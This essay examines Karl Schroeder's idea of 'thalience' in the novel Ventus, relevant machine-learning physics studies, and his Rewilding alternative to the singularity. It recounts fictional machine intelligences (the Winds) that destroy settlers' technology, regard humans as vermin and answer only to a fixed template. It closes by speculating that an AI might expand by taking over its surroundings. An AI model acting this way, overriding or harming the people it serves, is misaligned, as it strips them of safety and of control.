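# Karl Schroeder's "thalience" as an alternative to the technological singularity

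## What is thalience, and how does the novel Ventus present it?

Karl Schroeder coined the word "thalience" for his science fiction novel *Ventus* (Tor Books, 2000). It means an attempt to let nature, or an artificial mind, describe the world and itself in categories that do not come from humans. Schroeder is a Canadian professional futurist and the author of more than ten books. He mentions on his website that he has his own consultancy and that the Canadian army commissioned him to write a future military scenario as a story.

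The technological singularity is a much better-known rival to thalience. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007) thought it plausible that people would fairly soon build or become beings that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Vinge wrote that what happens after that point is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

Vinge's definition ranks minds by ability, whereas thalience concerns where a mind gets its concepts, so a thalient system need not be smarter than anyone. Schroeder later opposed the singularity by name, but under the heading of the Rewilding, a future in which the world grows more self-willed and intelligence is not the main driver of change. Superhuman intelligence is common in *Ventus*, but it is not the source of the trouble on the planet Ventus. In her Reactor review, *The interesting question of thalience*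 (2009), Jo Walton points out that the wider galaxy is full of AIs that have refined themselves into something like gods, and that singularities happen there all the time without normally causing trouble.

Schroeder worked on *Ventus* off and on for seven years. In *My first novel*, he recalls that he had written several novels to suit the market and sold none of them, so he decided to write one for himself, sure that nobody would buy it. In 2007 he put the full text online for free under a Creative Commons licence. The novel begins with a quotation from *The Successor to Science*, an imaginary work published in 2076 by the fictional Marjorie Cadille: "Frankenstein's monster speaks: the computer. But where are its words coming from?" Cadille wonders whether the machine is merely repeating our own wisdom on request, or whether something else is speaking, a voice people have always dreamed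 of hearing.

### A planet that names its own parts

Ventus is an engineered world. Schroeder explains in *Alien Phenomenology, Object Oriented Ontology, and Ventus* that its designers wanted more than air and soil. They imagined a nanotechnology that would dissolve into everything on the surface and investigate it. The particles in a tree, rock or hill would work out what they were in. Each object could then tell the human settlers how they could use it: "I am flint, you can build a fire with me."

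To do this job, the system had to be able to invent its own categories. Schroeder states this requirement without arguing for it, but Will Sargent gives a reason in Terse Systems' *Thalience and the Semantic Web*. Matter changes form. A grain of sand becomes part of a rock, the rock becomes part of a brick, and at each stage the Winds (later generations' name for the planet's machine intelligences) have to exchange information about what the thing now is and does. When they have no clear word for it, they invent one and spread it among themselves. As a result, a person can talk to a single grain but has no hope of talking to the desert, which is the joint intelligence of billions of grains. Schroeder reproduces this passage on his own page for the novel, so he presumably agrees with it. Sargent adds that the Winds had to revise their concepts several times before they could manage a planetary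 ecology. If so, they could not have made the planet habitable for the settlers without inventing categories.

To show the system at work, Schroeder picks out a passage in which Jordan Mason, a young stonemason with implants in his head that let him hear the Winds, sits by a lake at dusk and gradually makes out the voices of the waves. Each wave has its own name. He follows one as it breaks around a rock, and its voice splits with the water into many voices, until they all vanish in the turbulence. The nanotechnology decides for itself what counts as one thing, since human languages do not give proper names to things that last a few seconds, and a naming scheme designed for the convenience of settlers would have had little reason to.

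In Schroeder's description, when the settlers arrived, the nanotechnology quickly saw them in the terms it had developed, not as they wished to be seen. It destroyed their technologies, which competed with its own, and set about fitting the people into the artificial ecosystem. To the settlers this looked like a breakdown, because the machines that were supposed to serve them did not recognise them.

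Schroeder writes that the Winds knocked the settlers back to the stone age, which slightly overstates how primitive the society in the book is. The opening chapter of *Ventus* (2023), in the Spanish edition he authorised, has a manor house, a visiting official with a steam carriage, and a crew of labourers under Jordan's father, the estate's hereditary master mason. After centuries under the Winds, people police themselves. One labourer wants to smash the carriage for safety's sake, and prays that the Winds will keep inventors away.

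A Wind can still talk to humans and even negotiate with them. This qualifies Gautham Shenoy's statement, in his introduction to a FactorDaily interview with Schroeder, that the Winds lost the ability to communicate with humans when they became thalient. During a siege, a general named Lavin approaches one of the Diadem Swans, Winds that descend from the planet's moon as human-shaped figures of flame, and asks for the name of the person they are hunting. The Swan answers, in ordinary speech, that they do not know names. Lavin agrees to help with the search, and in return the Swan will let him command his men. When his soldiers produce a captive, the Swan identifies her by the "pathology" in her skin and skull, meaning her off-world implants. The Swan can converse with Lavin but has no use for the category of a named person. Sargent makes the same diagnosis in general terms, attributing the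 failure to what the Winds mean by their words rather than to a limit in the language.

The captive, Calandria May, is an agent from off the planet, and the Swans later remake her as a Wind with the body of a great white cat. Running through the scrub, she now hears the world singing around her and remembers with amusement that she used to take the same sound for senseless chatter.

### Mediation and Thalience

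Sargent describes two competing "language-games" on Ventus, borrowing Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a use of words that belongs to a whole way of acting. Some Winds kept to the original plan and still use the language-game that the colonists brought with them, while the others speak Thalience. The colonists' version is called Mediation in both the English text of *Ventus* and the Spanish edition, though Sargent misprints it as "Meditation". Mediation also makes better sense, since a mediator carries messages between two parties.

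In the novel, mediation and thalience are also the names of factions, which are close to civil war. Mediation's Winds look after the ground from their stronghold at the Titans' Gates, the centre of the planet's desalination works. Thalience has the sky, the moon and the Swans. Jordan tells Armiger, a being sent to Ventus by a rogue AI called 3340 to take over the Winds, in roughly these words: "Thalience rules the world, but Thalience is mad." A *Booklist* review that Schroeder quotes on his page for the novel divides the Winds into pro-human and antihuman camps.

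Chapter 38 makes Mediation look much less friendly to humans than it first seems. Thalience regards humans as vermin, while Mediation sides with Jordan, shelters him and gives him command of machinery that can raise storms or reverse a winter. But Mediation helps Jordan because it takes him for a link to its original programming. It offers to heal him but will not heal his companion Tamsin, only because she cannot talk to it. When he asks for protection, it sends hundreds of animals, and only its control keeps predators and prey lying peacefully together around the camp. Tamsin weeps because she feels that nature has blessed her. The next day a bear in the escort tears out the throat of the gazelle trotting beside it, and the other animals walk around the carcass and move on.

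Jordan wonders aloud whether people were meant to treat every living thing on the planet as a puppet or a slave. If Mediation wants to go back to that, he says, he can understand Thalience's position. He also thinks that Thalience, though a tyrant, loves the life on Ventus, and he is not sure that Mediation does. This is the best argument for thalience in the story, and Schroeder gives it to a character whom Thalience has spent months trying to catch. A world that answers every human wish has no voice of its own, and knowing this makes everything seem less valuable to Jordan.

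Thalience does not guarantee human safety in the novel. The only fixed constraint on the Winds is that none of them can refuse an order that preserves the planet's ecological template, which every Wind can consult and none can change. Once they have satisfied the template, they may do as they please. If the Swans found an ecologically safe way to wipe out all human life on Ventus, they could try it. The designers bound their machines to a purpose that held for centuries, but it did not protect the settlers.

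Schroeder rejects the reading of *Ventus* as a cautionary tale about technology run amok, though some early readers took it as something close to that. The *Publishers Weekly* notice from 2000 says that something went wrong and the Winds never gave up control. Schroeder wrote that the novel "wasn't really that at all"; he had wanted to write about how objects see other objects, and at the time had nobody to discuss it with. He gave this account more than a decade later, so it deserves some suspicion, but the chapter with the animals supports it, as do other reviews on his page for the book. The *New York Review of Science Fiction* called it a pagan novel that disputes the human claim to define the essence of everything else, and Norman Spinrad, in *Asimov's*, said its subject was how being arises out of artifact. The cautionary reading still has some basis in the plot, because the settlers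 do lose their technology, even if the cause is a difference over categories.

### The word and its three senses

Walton explains the name by saying that Thalia was the muse of nature and that on Ventus she has a voice. Thalia is the muse of comedy and pastoral poetry in Greek tradition, but Walton's description seems to come from the novel. The translator of the Spanish edition, who signs as Artifacs, reports in a preface that the book presents the word as a deliberate allusion to "silent Thalia", the muse of Nature. The word "silent" matters more than the mythology, because Schroeder wanted a name for a voice that nobody has heard yet.

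Walton's review quotes the novel's two definitions of thalience. The first is the effort to give nature a voice "without that voice being ours in disguise". According to the same passage, this is the only way for an artificial intelligence to ground its identity in something truly independent of its creator. The second, from the machine's point of view, is "a dream of no longer being an artificial intelligence, but of being self-determined", free of the fear that its every word and thought merely repeats a human's. Characters in the novel call this the Pinocchio Change, after the puppet who becomes a real boy.

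Giving nature a voice is not quite the same as self-determination. Another party, such as a human engineer, could give nature a voice, whereas self-determination is something an AI wants for itself. The Winds do not fully achieve self-determination, because they made their own categories but cannot disobey the template that humans wrote.

In 2012 Schroeder added a different kind of definition. He wrote that thalience comes about when people "find (or deliberately create)" things that are clearly objects but behave as only subjects, or things with a point of view, are supposed to. A thalient entity is "neither object nor subject, or perhaps it's both". Bruce Sterling had just discussed the philosopher Graham Harman in *Wired*. Harman's object-oriented philosophy treats things as real apart from human access to them, and Schroeder thought he had been writing about the same idea for nearly two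 decades. He wanted to stake his claim to it. His definition therefore restates the novel in a vocabulary he came across later. It is also broader than the earlier definitions, because "find" includes things that nobody built. Schroeder told FactorDaily that aliens would count as thalient too.

Thalience therefore refers to a way of knowing, a condition of an AI's independence, and a kind of entity. As a way of knowing, it is what the nanotechnology does at the lake when it divides up the water by distinctions that no human taught it. As a condition of independence, it allows the Winds to have a point of view at all and to stop speaking only for their makers. As a kind of entity, it is a stone or wave that talks, when we would normally expect such a thing only to be talked about.

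Something can be thalient in one of these three senses without being thalient in the others. The flint that announces itself is an object behaving like a subject, so it seems to pass the 2012 test. But it announces that you can build a fire with it, which describes the stone from the settlers' point of view. By the novel's definition, this is the human voice in disguise. A machine could also sort the world in a wholly inhuman way without any dream of self-determination or fear of being a parrot. Outside fiction, Schroeder developed the way of knowing furthest, asking whether machines left to do science by themselves would arrive at a physics that humans could follow.

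## Could machines do science in categories that are not ours?

Schroeder took up this question outside the novel, in an essay on his website. He presents thalience there as a "successor to science", the phrase that gave Marjorie Cadille's imaginary book its title. FoAM, a network of artists and engineers, quotes the core of the essay on its page *Thalience*, where Schroeder asks what would happen if people could "separate the activity of science from the human researchers who conduct it".

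Schroeder imagines a robot that does physics experiments and builds an internal model of the world from the results. The first version only stacks blocks and knocks them over. Its designers make later versions more sophisticated, combine them with von Neumann machines, which can build copies of themselves, and release them on the Moon. There the robots multiply, share their findings and refine their models. In his interview with FactorDaily, he asked whether machines that developed and tested their own theories, keeping the most accurate ones as people do, would need ideas such as particles, flow or energy at all.

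Being on the Moon keeps the robots away from people who might correct them, but their designers still influence them. The designers chose the sensors and decided what counts as a wrong prediction. Somebody also gave the first robot blocks, which are objects that people already count and stack. The copies inherit these choices. The robots also need a common vocabulary early on to pool their findings, and a later robot might struggle to abandon it.

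Schroeder seems aware of part of this problem. His nearest real examples are planetary probes and rovers. He told FactorDaily that for now they only follow the algorithms people gave them, and he wondered whose knowledge it would be once they could evolve their own responses to new situations.

### An aircraft with nobody aboard

Schroeder's argument that a machine's knowledge can be more than human opinion starts with autonomous aircraft. The plane's computer contains a theory of aerodynamics and uses it to take off, fly and land. If the theory were "merely a human artifact", he argued, the plane couldn't do this on its own, yet its model works even when no human is around. He concluded that our technology, rather than philosophical argument, proves that objective knowledge is possible.

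This is close to the no-miracles argument in philosophy of science, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. The argument works well enough against someone who thinks aerodynamics is only a story people tell. But calling a theory a human construct can mean that its success depends on people, or that its concepts came from people. The aircraft is evidence against the first claim but has no bearing on the second. Engineers still describe its flight with human concepts such as lift, drag and angle of attack. Similarly, a clock keeps good time in an empty house, even though people invented the hours it counts.

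A thalient system has to form its own categories, which an autopilot doesn't do. Schroeder said that thalience extends the aircraft example "one step further", but that step is his entire claim, and the example gives no reason to expect a machine to take it.

Even the claim about objectivity is weaker than it looks, because a model can work with nobody present and still be wrong about what the world contains. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. No such sphere exists, but a computer could use the same method to bring an empty ship into port.

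### What networks find in the orbits of planets

Researchers have since built something like the mind of Schroeder's robot, without the body. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict the positions of planets. It did so accurately, but when they trained it further to give the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

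In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network's nonsensical law was at least partly an unintended effect of how people encoded the data, which makes it a doubtful example of thalience. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so nothing in the input marked neighbouring bins as neighbouring places. Training only partly corrected this, and the best match between the network's codes and the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Liu and colleagues argue that without accurate positions, the network could not reliably recover distances, let alone gravitational force.

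Liu and colleagues then gave a network plain coordinates, added noise during training to make it robust, and varied how many past positions it received. With only two positions, the network's internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). With a hundred, it encoded the shape of the ellipse instead (about 0.998), and the force less exactly (about 0.9). The experimenters' choice of how many positions to supply therefore determined whether the network represented orbits by force, as Newton did, or by shape, as Kepler did.

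Both descriptions are human ones, but this is weak evidence against thalience because the researchers searched the network's activity for quantities they already had names for. They acknowledge that this kind of probing requires knowing in advance what to look for, so it could have missed a third way of describing an orbit.

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, gave their networks more freedom. For each physical system, a network learned a single quantity that depended on position and velocity. It then predicted acceleration by combining terms from a set of 172 candidates built from that quantity and its derivatives. The researchers trained many copies from different random starting points and treated each as a separate scientist. On a simple spring or pendulum, more than 90% of the copies learned something like the Hamiltonian, which in these cases is kinetic plus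 potential energy. On harder systems they moved towards the Lagrangian, which in ordinary mechanics is kinetic minus potential energy. Physicists have used both since at least the nineteenth century.

The networks seem to arrive at energy, at least, without being told to, but the 90% figure comes from a sorting rule with only two outcomes. Fu and colleagues fitted each learned quantity as a mixture of kinetic and potential energy, then called it Hamiltonian if the two parts had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs differed. A network that had learned a wholly foreign theory would still have received one of the two labels. The result on a double pendulum is harder to dismiss, because the Lagrangian fitted the networks' working with an R² of 0.97, against 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. Even there, people had drawn the list of 172 terms from the mathematics in which Lagrangians are easy to write.

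The same experiments show how easily a familiar theory can look alien. One network, trained only on data from a weight on a spring, kept 42 significant terms where a physicist needs one. Most of these terms turned out to be strongly correlated, so they mainly represented the same theory many times. Someone who saw only the 42 terms might have mistaken them for new physics.

None of these networks did experiments. People simulated the data and gave the networks positions, sometimes with velocities. Choosing to measure those quantities is already a good part of mechanics. The Moon robots would have to make that choice themselves or inherit it from people.

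### Choosing a favourite physics

If the robots developed a physics very unlike ours that predicted events equally well, Schroeder told FactorDaily, we could choose whichever model we found most appealing, for aesthetic or spiritual reasons. He thinks we are already in this position. Quantum mechanics and relativity are equally "true", he said, but contradict each other about what the world is made of, so perhaps we should ask which one is our favourite.

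Quantum mechanics and relativity are a poor example of theories we could choose between. In *Thalience and transapient perspective*, a 2013 discussion of the essay on the forum of the science fiction project Orion's Arm, one contributor objected that the two theories explain the universe at very different scales and don't compete to explain the same thing. Physicists have also successfully combined quantum mechanics with special relativity, and the unsolved conflict is with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Satellite navigation needs both quantum mechanics and relativity, because its atomic clocks work by quantum transitions and its engineers must correct them for relativistic effects.

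The contributor suggested string theory and loop quantum gravity as a better pair. Both try to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, but neither has the record of tested predictions that Schroeder's condition requires. His point would be stronger with the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics. The many-worlds account, in which the universe keeps branching, makes the same predictions for ordinary experiments as the pilot-wave account, in which a wave steers particles along definite paths. People therefore have to choose between them on other grounds, or decline to choose.

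The forum contributor would apply Occam's razor before turning to taste, preferring the theory with fewer assumptions. If the theories still tied, a person could pick the one they liked, while remembering that the others were just as likely to be true. This advice is sensible for human theories but harder to follow with thalient ones, because how many assumptions a theory makes depends partly on the vocabulary used to state it. A robot might have one primitive term for something that takes us a page to express, and vice versa, so each side could find its own physics simpler.

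A tie between two models may also be temporary. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces. The researchers still prefer the force-based model because they speculate that a mechanism will carry over to unfamiliar situations where a fitted curve would fail. If they're right, the worse model can match or even outperform the better one until both are tested on something new.

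Shenoy, the interviewer, raised a different objection, that human bias could return when humans choose among the machines' models. Schroeder accepted that thalience "circles back around to humanity", but replied that by then we are no longer dealing with merely human insights. This answer is fair, though limited. People can choose a theory they didn't create, and a biased choice from a list that includes non-human theories is still different from a choice among human theories alone.

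You have to understand a theory to choose it for its beauty. In Terse Systems, Sargent argues that humans would very probably not understand concepts invented by an AI, and that we would need something like diplomacy to translate between its language and ours. That translation would put the theory into our categories. The more foreign a model was, the less we could judge it by taste, and we would be left comparing predictions. Schroeder's free choice therefore works best for models close to our own concepts, which we least need a machine to invent.

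### The thing in itself, and a drum that nobody hears

Shenoy also asked whether thalience was a search for the "thing in itself". Immanuel Kant held that we know things only as they appear to us, ordered by our own forms of perception and thought, and cannot know what they are in themselves. Schroeder told FactorDaily that thalience directly challenges Kant, and asked, "why not give that thing a voice of its own?" He suggested that an alien or an artificial intelligence would literally be "the Other given voice".

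He changes the subject between those two remarks. A rock is a thing in itself, but a robot that studies rocks is another observer, as we are. Its model describes how rocks appear to a machine with those sensors and that memory, so it faces the same limit we do. *Ventus* obscures this by putting the investigator inside the rock. But the nanotechnology in a piece of flint still has to work out that it is in flint, and presumably it could be wrong.

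Schroeder had already given a more careful version of the idea in June 2012, when he sided with philosophers who reject correlationism. Quentin Meillassoux uses that term for the view that we can speak only of the world as it is for us, not as it is in itself. In *The dignity of the real*, Schroeder wrote that the heroine of his second novel about these ideas had been fighting correlationism before he knew the word.

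That novel is *Lady of Mazes*, a prequel set centuries before *Ventus*. Livia Kodaly, a young musician, lives on a vast ring-shaped habitat whose people inhabit overlapping realities called manifolds, each with its own culture and technology. The AIs that sustain the manifolds don't talk to the inhabitants but respond to what people value. In one manifold, built around music, every human has died. It still exists because water dripping from a rain barrel keeps beating a single drum that the drummers left behind.

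Livia's peers want to close the manifold and take over its resources, but she slips in late one night and replaces the failing drum. She later explains that she was "honoring the existence and dignity of a reality independent of my own".

The scene is moving, but it does little to refute correlationism. The drum matters because people who are now dead cared about music, so the reality Livia honours still depends on humans, even though it doesn't depend on her. The beat also has a kind of audience, because although it reaches nobody's ears, as Livia puts it, the machinery must register it somehow or the manifold would close. The episode works much better as a picture of things that continue to interact after the people have gone.

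This is roughly what object-oriented ontology is about. According to FoAM's notes on Ian Bogost's *Alien Phenomenology*, its central idea is that nothing has special status, and plumbers, cotton and sandstone all exist equally. No object has full access to any other, so human perception is one of many ways in which objects relate. Schroeder wrote that Livia gives up the belief that nothing is real outside the relation between humans and the world, but keeps the belief that "reality is always mediated". He thought this combination put him in "substantial agreement" with Graham Harman.

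Thalience can't deliver everything its descriptions promise if Harman is right that no object has direct access to another. *Thalience*, an essay by Kuzmanović and Gaffney for FoAM, quotes Schroeder's hope that "rather than us asking what reality is, reality itself can tell us". But a robot is an object too, so on Harman's view its account of a rock is one more perspective on the rock. Bogost is blunter, writing in the passages FoAM copied out that microprocessors and mountain summits can no more communicate with us than an alien whose science we could never recognise. He wants philosophers to write "speculative fictions" of what goes on inside things. By the standard of *Ventus*, these fictions would still be in a human voice, which Bogost doesn't try to disguise.

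Schroeder can keep a smaller and seemingly better claim, that a second kind of knower would give us descriptions of the world that don't come from humans, though its access to the world would be mediated too. Correlationism gets much of its plausibility from the fact that every description we have ever read came from a human. If the Moon robots started from different concepts and also arrived at energy, we would have some reason to think that energy isn't just a habit of human minds. If they arrived at something different that worked equally well, we would learn that physics can do without energy. Neither inference holds if the robots got their concepts from us.

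### Telling a voice from an echo

In his introduction to the FactorDaily interview, Shenoy describes thalience as partly an attempt to find out whether a non-human mind is independent or a "parrot" that gives researchers what they expect to hear. This is especially hard to determine for large language models, because they learned from human writing.

A system can give the right answer without understanding it, so researchers also use representational similarity analysis, which compares the overall pattern of which items a person or a model treats as alike. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked people and four models to rate 240 sentences of dialogue for sarcasm, humour, emotion, conventionality, idiom and Gen Z slang. The models' ratings agreed strongly with people's, but all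 four models had different patterns of similarity from people, particularly for idiom and slang. GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. The researchers suggest that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations.

Other evidence suggests that models are becoming more like us. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models' ratings with people's across ten dimensions of meaning. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 all matched the human pattern better than the older GPT-3.5. Larger models tended to match better, but size accounted for only about 16% of the variation, and the match differed across dimensions. Bollepally and colleagues found that size had almost no effect across three models from Google's Gemma series. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and material.

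Either result is hard to use as evidence for or against thalience. When a language model groups things as we do, its agreement isn't independent evidence, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text that contains our groupings. A model that groups slang differently may have a concept of its own, or it may just have learned slang badly, which is usually why a child misuses a word.

A fairer test would use machines that had never read anything we wrote. The physics networks meet that condition, and training many copies from different starting points, as Fu and colleagues did, helps separate discoveries from accidents. An odd category deserves more attention if it appears in many runs, and would deserve still more if it predicted something our own categories missed. But someone would have to notice it first, and a probe can detect only what its users already thought to look for.

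Sargent ends his Terse Systems essay by imagining a machine that tries to explain a concept as dependent on machine culture as "punk" is on ours. People might not follow the explanation, but they could still observe how the machines used the concept. If one robot passed a new term to another, and the second robot then became better at predicting how a stack of blocks would fall, the term would have some content for the robots whether or not anyone could translate it. That wouldn't prove the concept was foreign to us. Repeated failures to translate it would be some evidence that it was, though they might only reflect our own limits as translators.

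## How does Schroeder's future differ from the technological singularity?

Schroeder's Moon robots would be worth listening to even if they were no smarter than people, because they might have concepts that people lack. He also doubts that intelligence matters as much as believers in the singularity think, but an earlier objection of his was only about timing. In *No time for the singularity* (2008), he granted for the sake of argument that computers would overtake human intelligence within about 25 years and rapidly make themselves godlike. But he argued that this would be too late for the climate. Unless people solved the problem within a decade, even godlike AIs couldn't help, since "no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible". He told his fellow science fiction writers to forget the singularity and write about the present.

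On this argument, superhuman intelligence might transform the world, but not in time. The appeal to irreversibility is too strong, because removing carbon dioxide from the air doesn't violate the laws of thermodynamics. It takes energy, which a superintelligence might be good at finding. The essay holds up better as a warning not to wait for rescue. Schroeder thought we had to assume we would rely on existing systems such as wind power.

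### A scenario that became a default

Schroeder made a more fundamental objection in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, posted on 12 August 2011 on the blog of Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer. He explained that futurists like him design against surprise rather than predict the future. They usually write several scenarios at once, often four, by picking two big uncertainties and combining two outcomes of each. The opposite approach is to plan for a "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen. His example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts France built along its German border before the Second World War.

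A scenario can also grow into what Schroeder calls a paradigm, a way of thinking with its own culture, champions and institutions. He reported that many people, particularly professional futurists, thought this had happened to the singularity. Proposing a different scenario is then not enough, because people will judge it by the old assumptions. Schroeder compared the challenge he wanted to "a line of panzers running right over" forts. In practice, he mostly starts from opposite assumptions and explores where they lead, rather than trying to refute the singularity.

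The singularity may never have been so dominant. Schroeder concedes in the same post that even its main champions aren't true believers, and he mentions a video in which he, Vinge, Stross and the novelist Alastair Reynolds take apart its "mythological structure". *Escaping the Default Future When Writing Science Fiction* (Schroeder, 2018) lists popular culture's default futures as an Orwellian dystopia, a post-apocalyptic wasteland and a space-faring urban civilisation, and does not include the singularity. It may have been a default mainly among futurists and the writers they read.

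Vinge's talk on the singularity not happening illustrates why Schroeder's distinction between a scenario and a paradigm is still useful. Vinge imagined old people in 2040 wondering where the singularity had gone. In this future, strong AI never arrives, and neither does nanotechnology that could assemble almost anything, because it would have depended on something like AI. So even without a singularity, intelligence still determines how far technology can go. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) had called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "precise cause" of the coming change, and Schroeder wanted to replace that assumption.

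### The Rewilding

Schroeder calls his rival paradigm the Rewilding. "Wild" originally meant self-willed, and he imagines a world that is self-willed "rather than willed by agencies", meaning intelligences of any kind, even artificial or divine. People once thought that fairies painted the dew on the grass and that God ordained the orbits of the planets. Schroeder sees the same thinking in believers in the singularity, who expect humans to build a semi-divine Designer of their own. In the Rewilding, nobody is in charge. "The flowers bedew themselves", evolution is design without a designer, and not even scientific law directs the planets.

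This is a clever account of why the singularity appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. Vinge's claim requires that better minds invent things faster, not that they stand outside nature. Human engineers are part of nature too, and they have changed the world a good deal in a few centuries.

The Rewilding also blurs the line between the artificial and the natural. Schroeder claims that the more efficient an artificial system is, the more it resembles a natural one, or simply is one. His two best examples appear in *Karl Schroeder*, Nikola Danaylov's (2012) interview for the Singularity Weblog. A baseball player catches a high ball without calculating its path, by running backward while covering the ball with the glove and keeping the arm at a fixed angle to the horizon. Schroeder calls such tricks "partial programs" because they rely on the surroundings for part of the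 calculation. Similarly, a town that lets local wetlands clean its water no longer needs a treatment plant.

He made a similar case in a 2009 talk to the O'Reilly Open Source Convention. According to one listener's notes, Immoderate Stoic's *Karl Schroeder on "Rewilding"*, he said that the next technological breakthrough would be understanding when not to control things. A healthy water table can filter water more efficiently than a filtration plant, but our economy can't easily represent the value of that service, so people build the plant and destroy the water table.

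The wetlands are a good example, but the general rule looks too strong. A solar panel turns far more of the sunlight it receives into usable energy than a leaf does, and no animal has wheels. Schroeder doesn't seem to follow the rule strictly himself. In the version he gave Danaylov, people still build a nuclear power plant if they need one, and they choose a natural partner only where it would provide the same result. Someone who expects a singularity could accept all of this sensible advice, and a superintelligence would presumably use wetlands too.

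Schroeder mainly disagrees with Vinge about what drives change. He argues that mind is always embodied, and that even our most transcendent thoughts belong to some body's evolved strategy. He also denies that intelligence and computation are equivalent. Citing the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, he says that computing is no different from other kinds of activity. If so, it would be odd to single out computing power as what determines the future. He concludes that no amount of intelligence can be the primary driver of change. In his words, "consciousness is the passenger, and values are the driver", and he holds that our physical form ultimately determines our values.

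Values might decide where a civilisation goes while intelligence decides how fast it gets there, and Vinge's claim was largely about speed. Schroeder's later fiction fits this division quite well. In his novella *The Million*, only a million people may live on Earth, and they inherit all of humanity's wealth and art. Schroeder came to the story by asking why humanity should expand without limit, which is a question about values. But robots and AI do the work that makes each of the million rich, and the arrangement would collapse without them.

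Schroeder has also suggested how superior intelligence could lose its advantage. At what he calls the technological maximum, machines can rapidly breed new designs by a kind of natural selection. Everyone has the same perfect model of physics and enough computing power, so nobody can build a device that others can't copy, and the result is a stalemate. In the definition that Danaylov published, Schroeder compared this to the biological stalemate on Earth before humans evolved. But human intelligence ended that stalemate, which weakens the comparison. Vinge referred to the same event when he predicted change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". A technological stalemate also requires everybody to reach the maximum at about the same time, and a group that got there a few years early might use its advantage before the others caught up.

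People were still discussing the singularity in 2026. Jack Clark (2026) used *Import AI 458* to publish an Oxford lecture on how to deal with AI's success as a technology, along with a story about what a positive singularity might look like. AI systems now produce original research, which suggests that machine intelligence drives some change, but Schroeder denies only that it is the primary driver. Most discoveries change how people live only after somebody pays for them, builds something and finds a use for it, so economic effects are a fairer test of his claim than research results. Rapid discovery with slow changes in output and employment would fit his view, though it would also fit the early years of a singularity. If the economy sped up along with machine intelligence, and people made few of the decisions in between, he would be wrong.

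Near the end of the 2011 post, Schroeder wrote that "all of these ideas could be wrong" and that it wasn't his job to determine whether they were. He wanted a second worldview good enough to place beside the singularity, and ideally a whole spectrum of them. In the 2012 interview he said the singularity was possible but not probable, and called it "a lens" that people should use along with others. He also complained that it was old, but a forecast's age doesn't make it wrong. The Rewilding can be useful as a lens even if it isn't true, but he doesn't give enough support for it to be relied on as a forecast of what AI will do.

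### How the Rewilding relates to thalience

Schroeder doesn't mention thalience in the 2011 post. In his interview with FactorDaily, he defends thalience against the fear of dangerous AI but doesn't mention the singularity. The link between the two is a book he planned to write. Schroeder (2009), in *My O'Reilly talk is now online*, called the Rewilding "the capstone" to the ideas in *Ventus* and *Lady of Mazes*. He thought the two novels formed a whole but left their point unfinished, and that a final book, *The Rewilding*, would complete it if he could pull it together in his own mind. When he later wrote about Bogost, he had been planning this third novel for five years and still tentatively called it *The Rewilding*.

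Setting thalience against the singularity is therefore an interpretation, though a fairly safe one. Vinge expects machines to surpass human intelligence, while neither of Schroeder's ideas uses the human mind as the standard for other minds. FoAM quotes him as saying, "We don't want machine copies of our own minds"; he wants to give the natural world a voice. His 2009 talk comes closest to joining the two ideas. According to Boing Boing's *Karl Schroeder on "rewilding"* (2009), he pictured a future in which even abstract things such as nature and politics take part directly in the economy and in online discussions. A wetland that filters water is wild in Schroeder's sense, but it isn't thalient. It would come much closer if it could take part in a town's budget discussions and describe the town in its own terms.

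Thalience would give an AI self-determination, which conflicts with the 2011 post's claim that "agency is an illusion". On that view, intelligence is only what we mean when we point at something and say it's acting intelligently. If the post is right, an AI that went through the Pinocchio Change would still have no agency, even if nobody controlled it.

Schroeder could probably reconcile them by reading "self-determined" the way he reads "wild". A river finds its own course without an inner self to choose it. An AI would be self-determined in the same sense if its categories came from its own dealings with the world rather than from its makers. This reading preserves the independence that thalience requires, but not the fear of being a parrot or the dream of escaping it, because both require an inner self.

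People may also not want machines with wills of their own. In CodeProject's copy of *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross wrote that he didn't want his self-driving car to argue with him about where to go. He credited Schroeder with an interesting solution, which Stross used in his own novel *Rule 34*. Stross first suggested that consciousness seems to be a mechanism for modelling internal states. If so, an engineer might aim that mechanism at something other than the machine itself, such as a brick, to use Schroeder's example.

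### Would a thalient AI be dangerous?

Shenoy asked how the optimism of thalience fit with warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and with the behaviour of the Winds. Schroeder told FactorDaily that the idea of a "rampaging AI" reflects a pretty immature view of intelligence. He based this on enaction, the view that thinking is part of a body's action in the world. On this view, no "brain in a box" reaches out and moves things around like a chess master. People think with their bodies, social systems and technical connections as well as their brains. Schroeder said that intelligence is always about something, and that only that something could be an ally or a threat.

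*Beyond disintegration* (Stendera, 2022) describes enaction as increasingly influential in philosophy and one of the dominant models of embodied cognition. It is one of several views that oppose the classical picture of thought as rule-based symbol manipulation, which underlies what people now call good old-fashioned AI. According to The Philosopher's *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction*, critics of the classical picture hold that even our ability to imagine complex geometry grew out of a basic bodily grasp of orientation and gesture. Schroeder calls enaction "the modern concept", which makes it sound more settled than it is.

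Even if enaction is right, it doesn't make AI safe. An AI with network access, money and people working for it isn't isolated from the world either. A mind that thinks with its surroundings could think better by taking over more of them, so enaction may give an AI an extra reason to expand.

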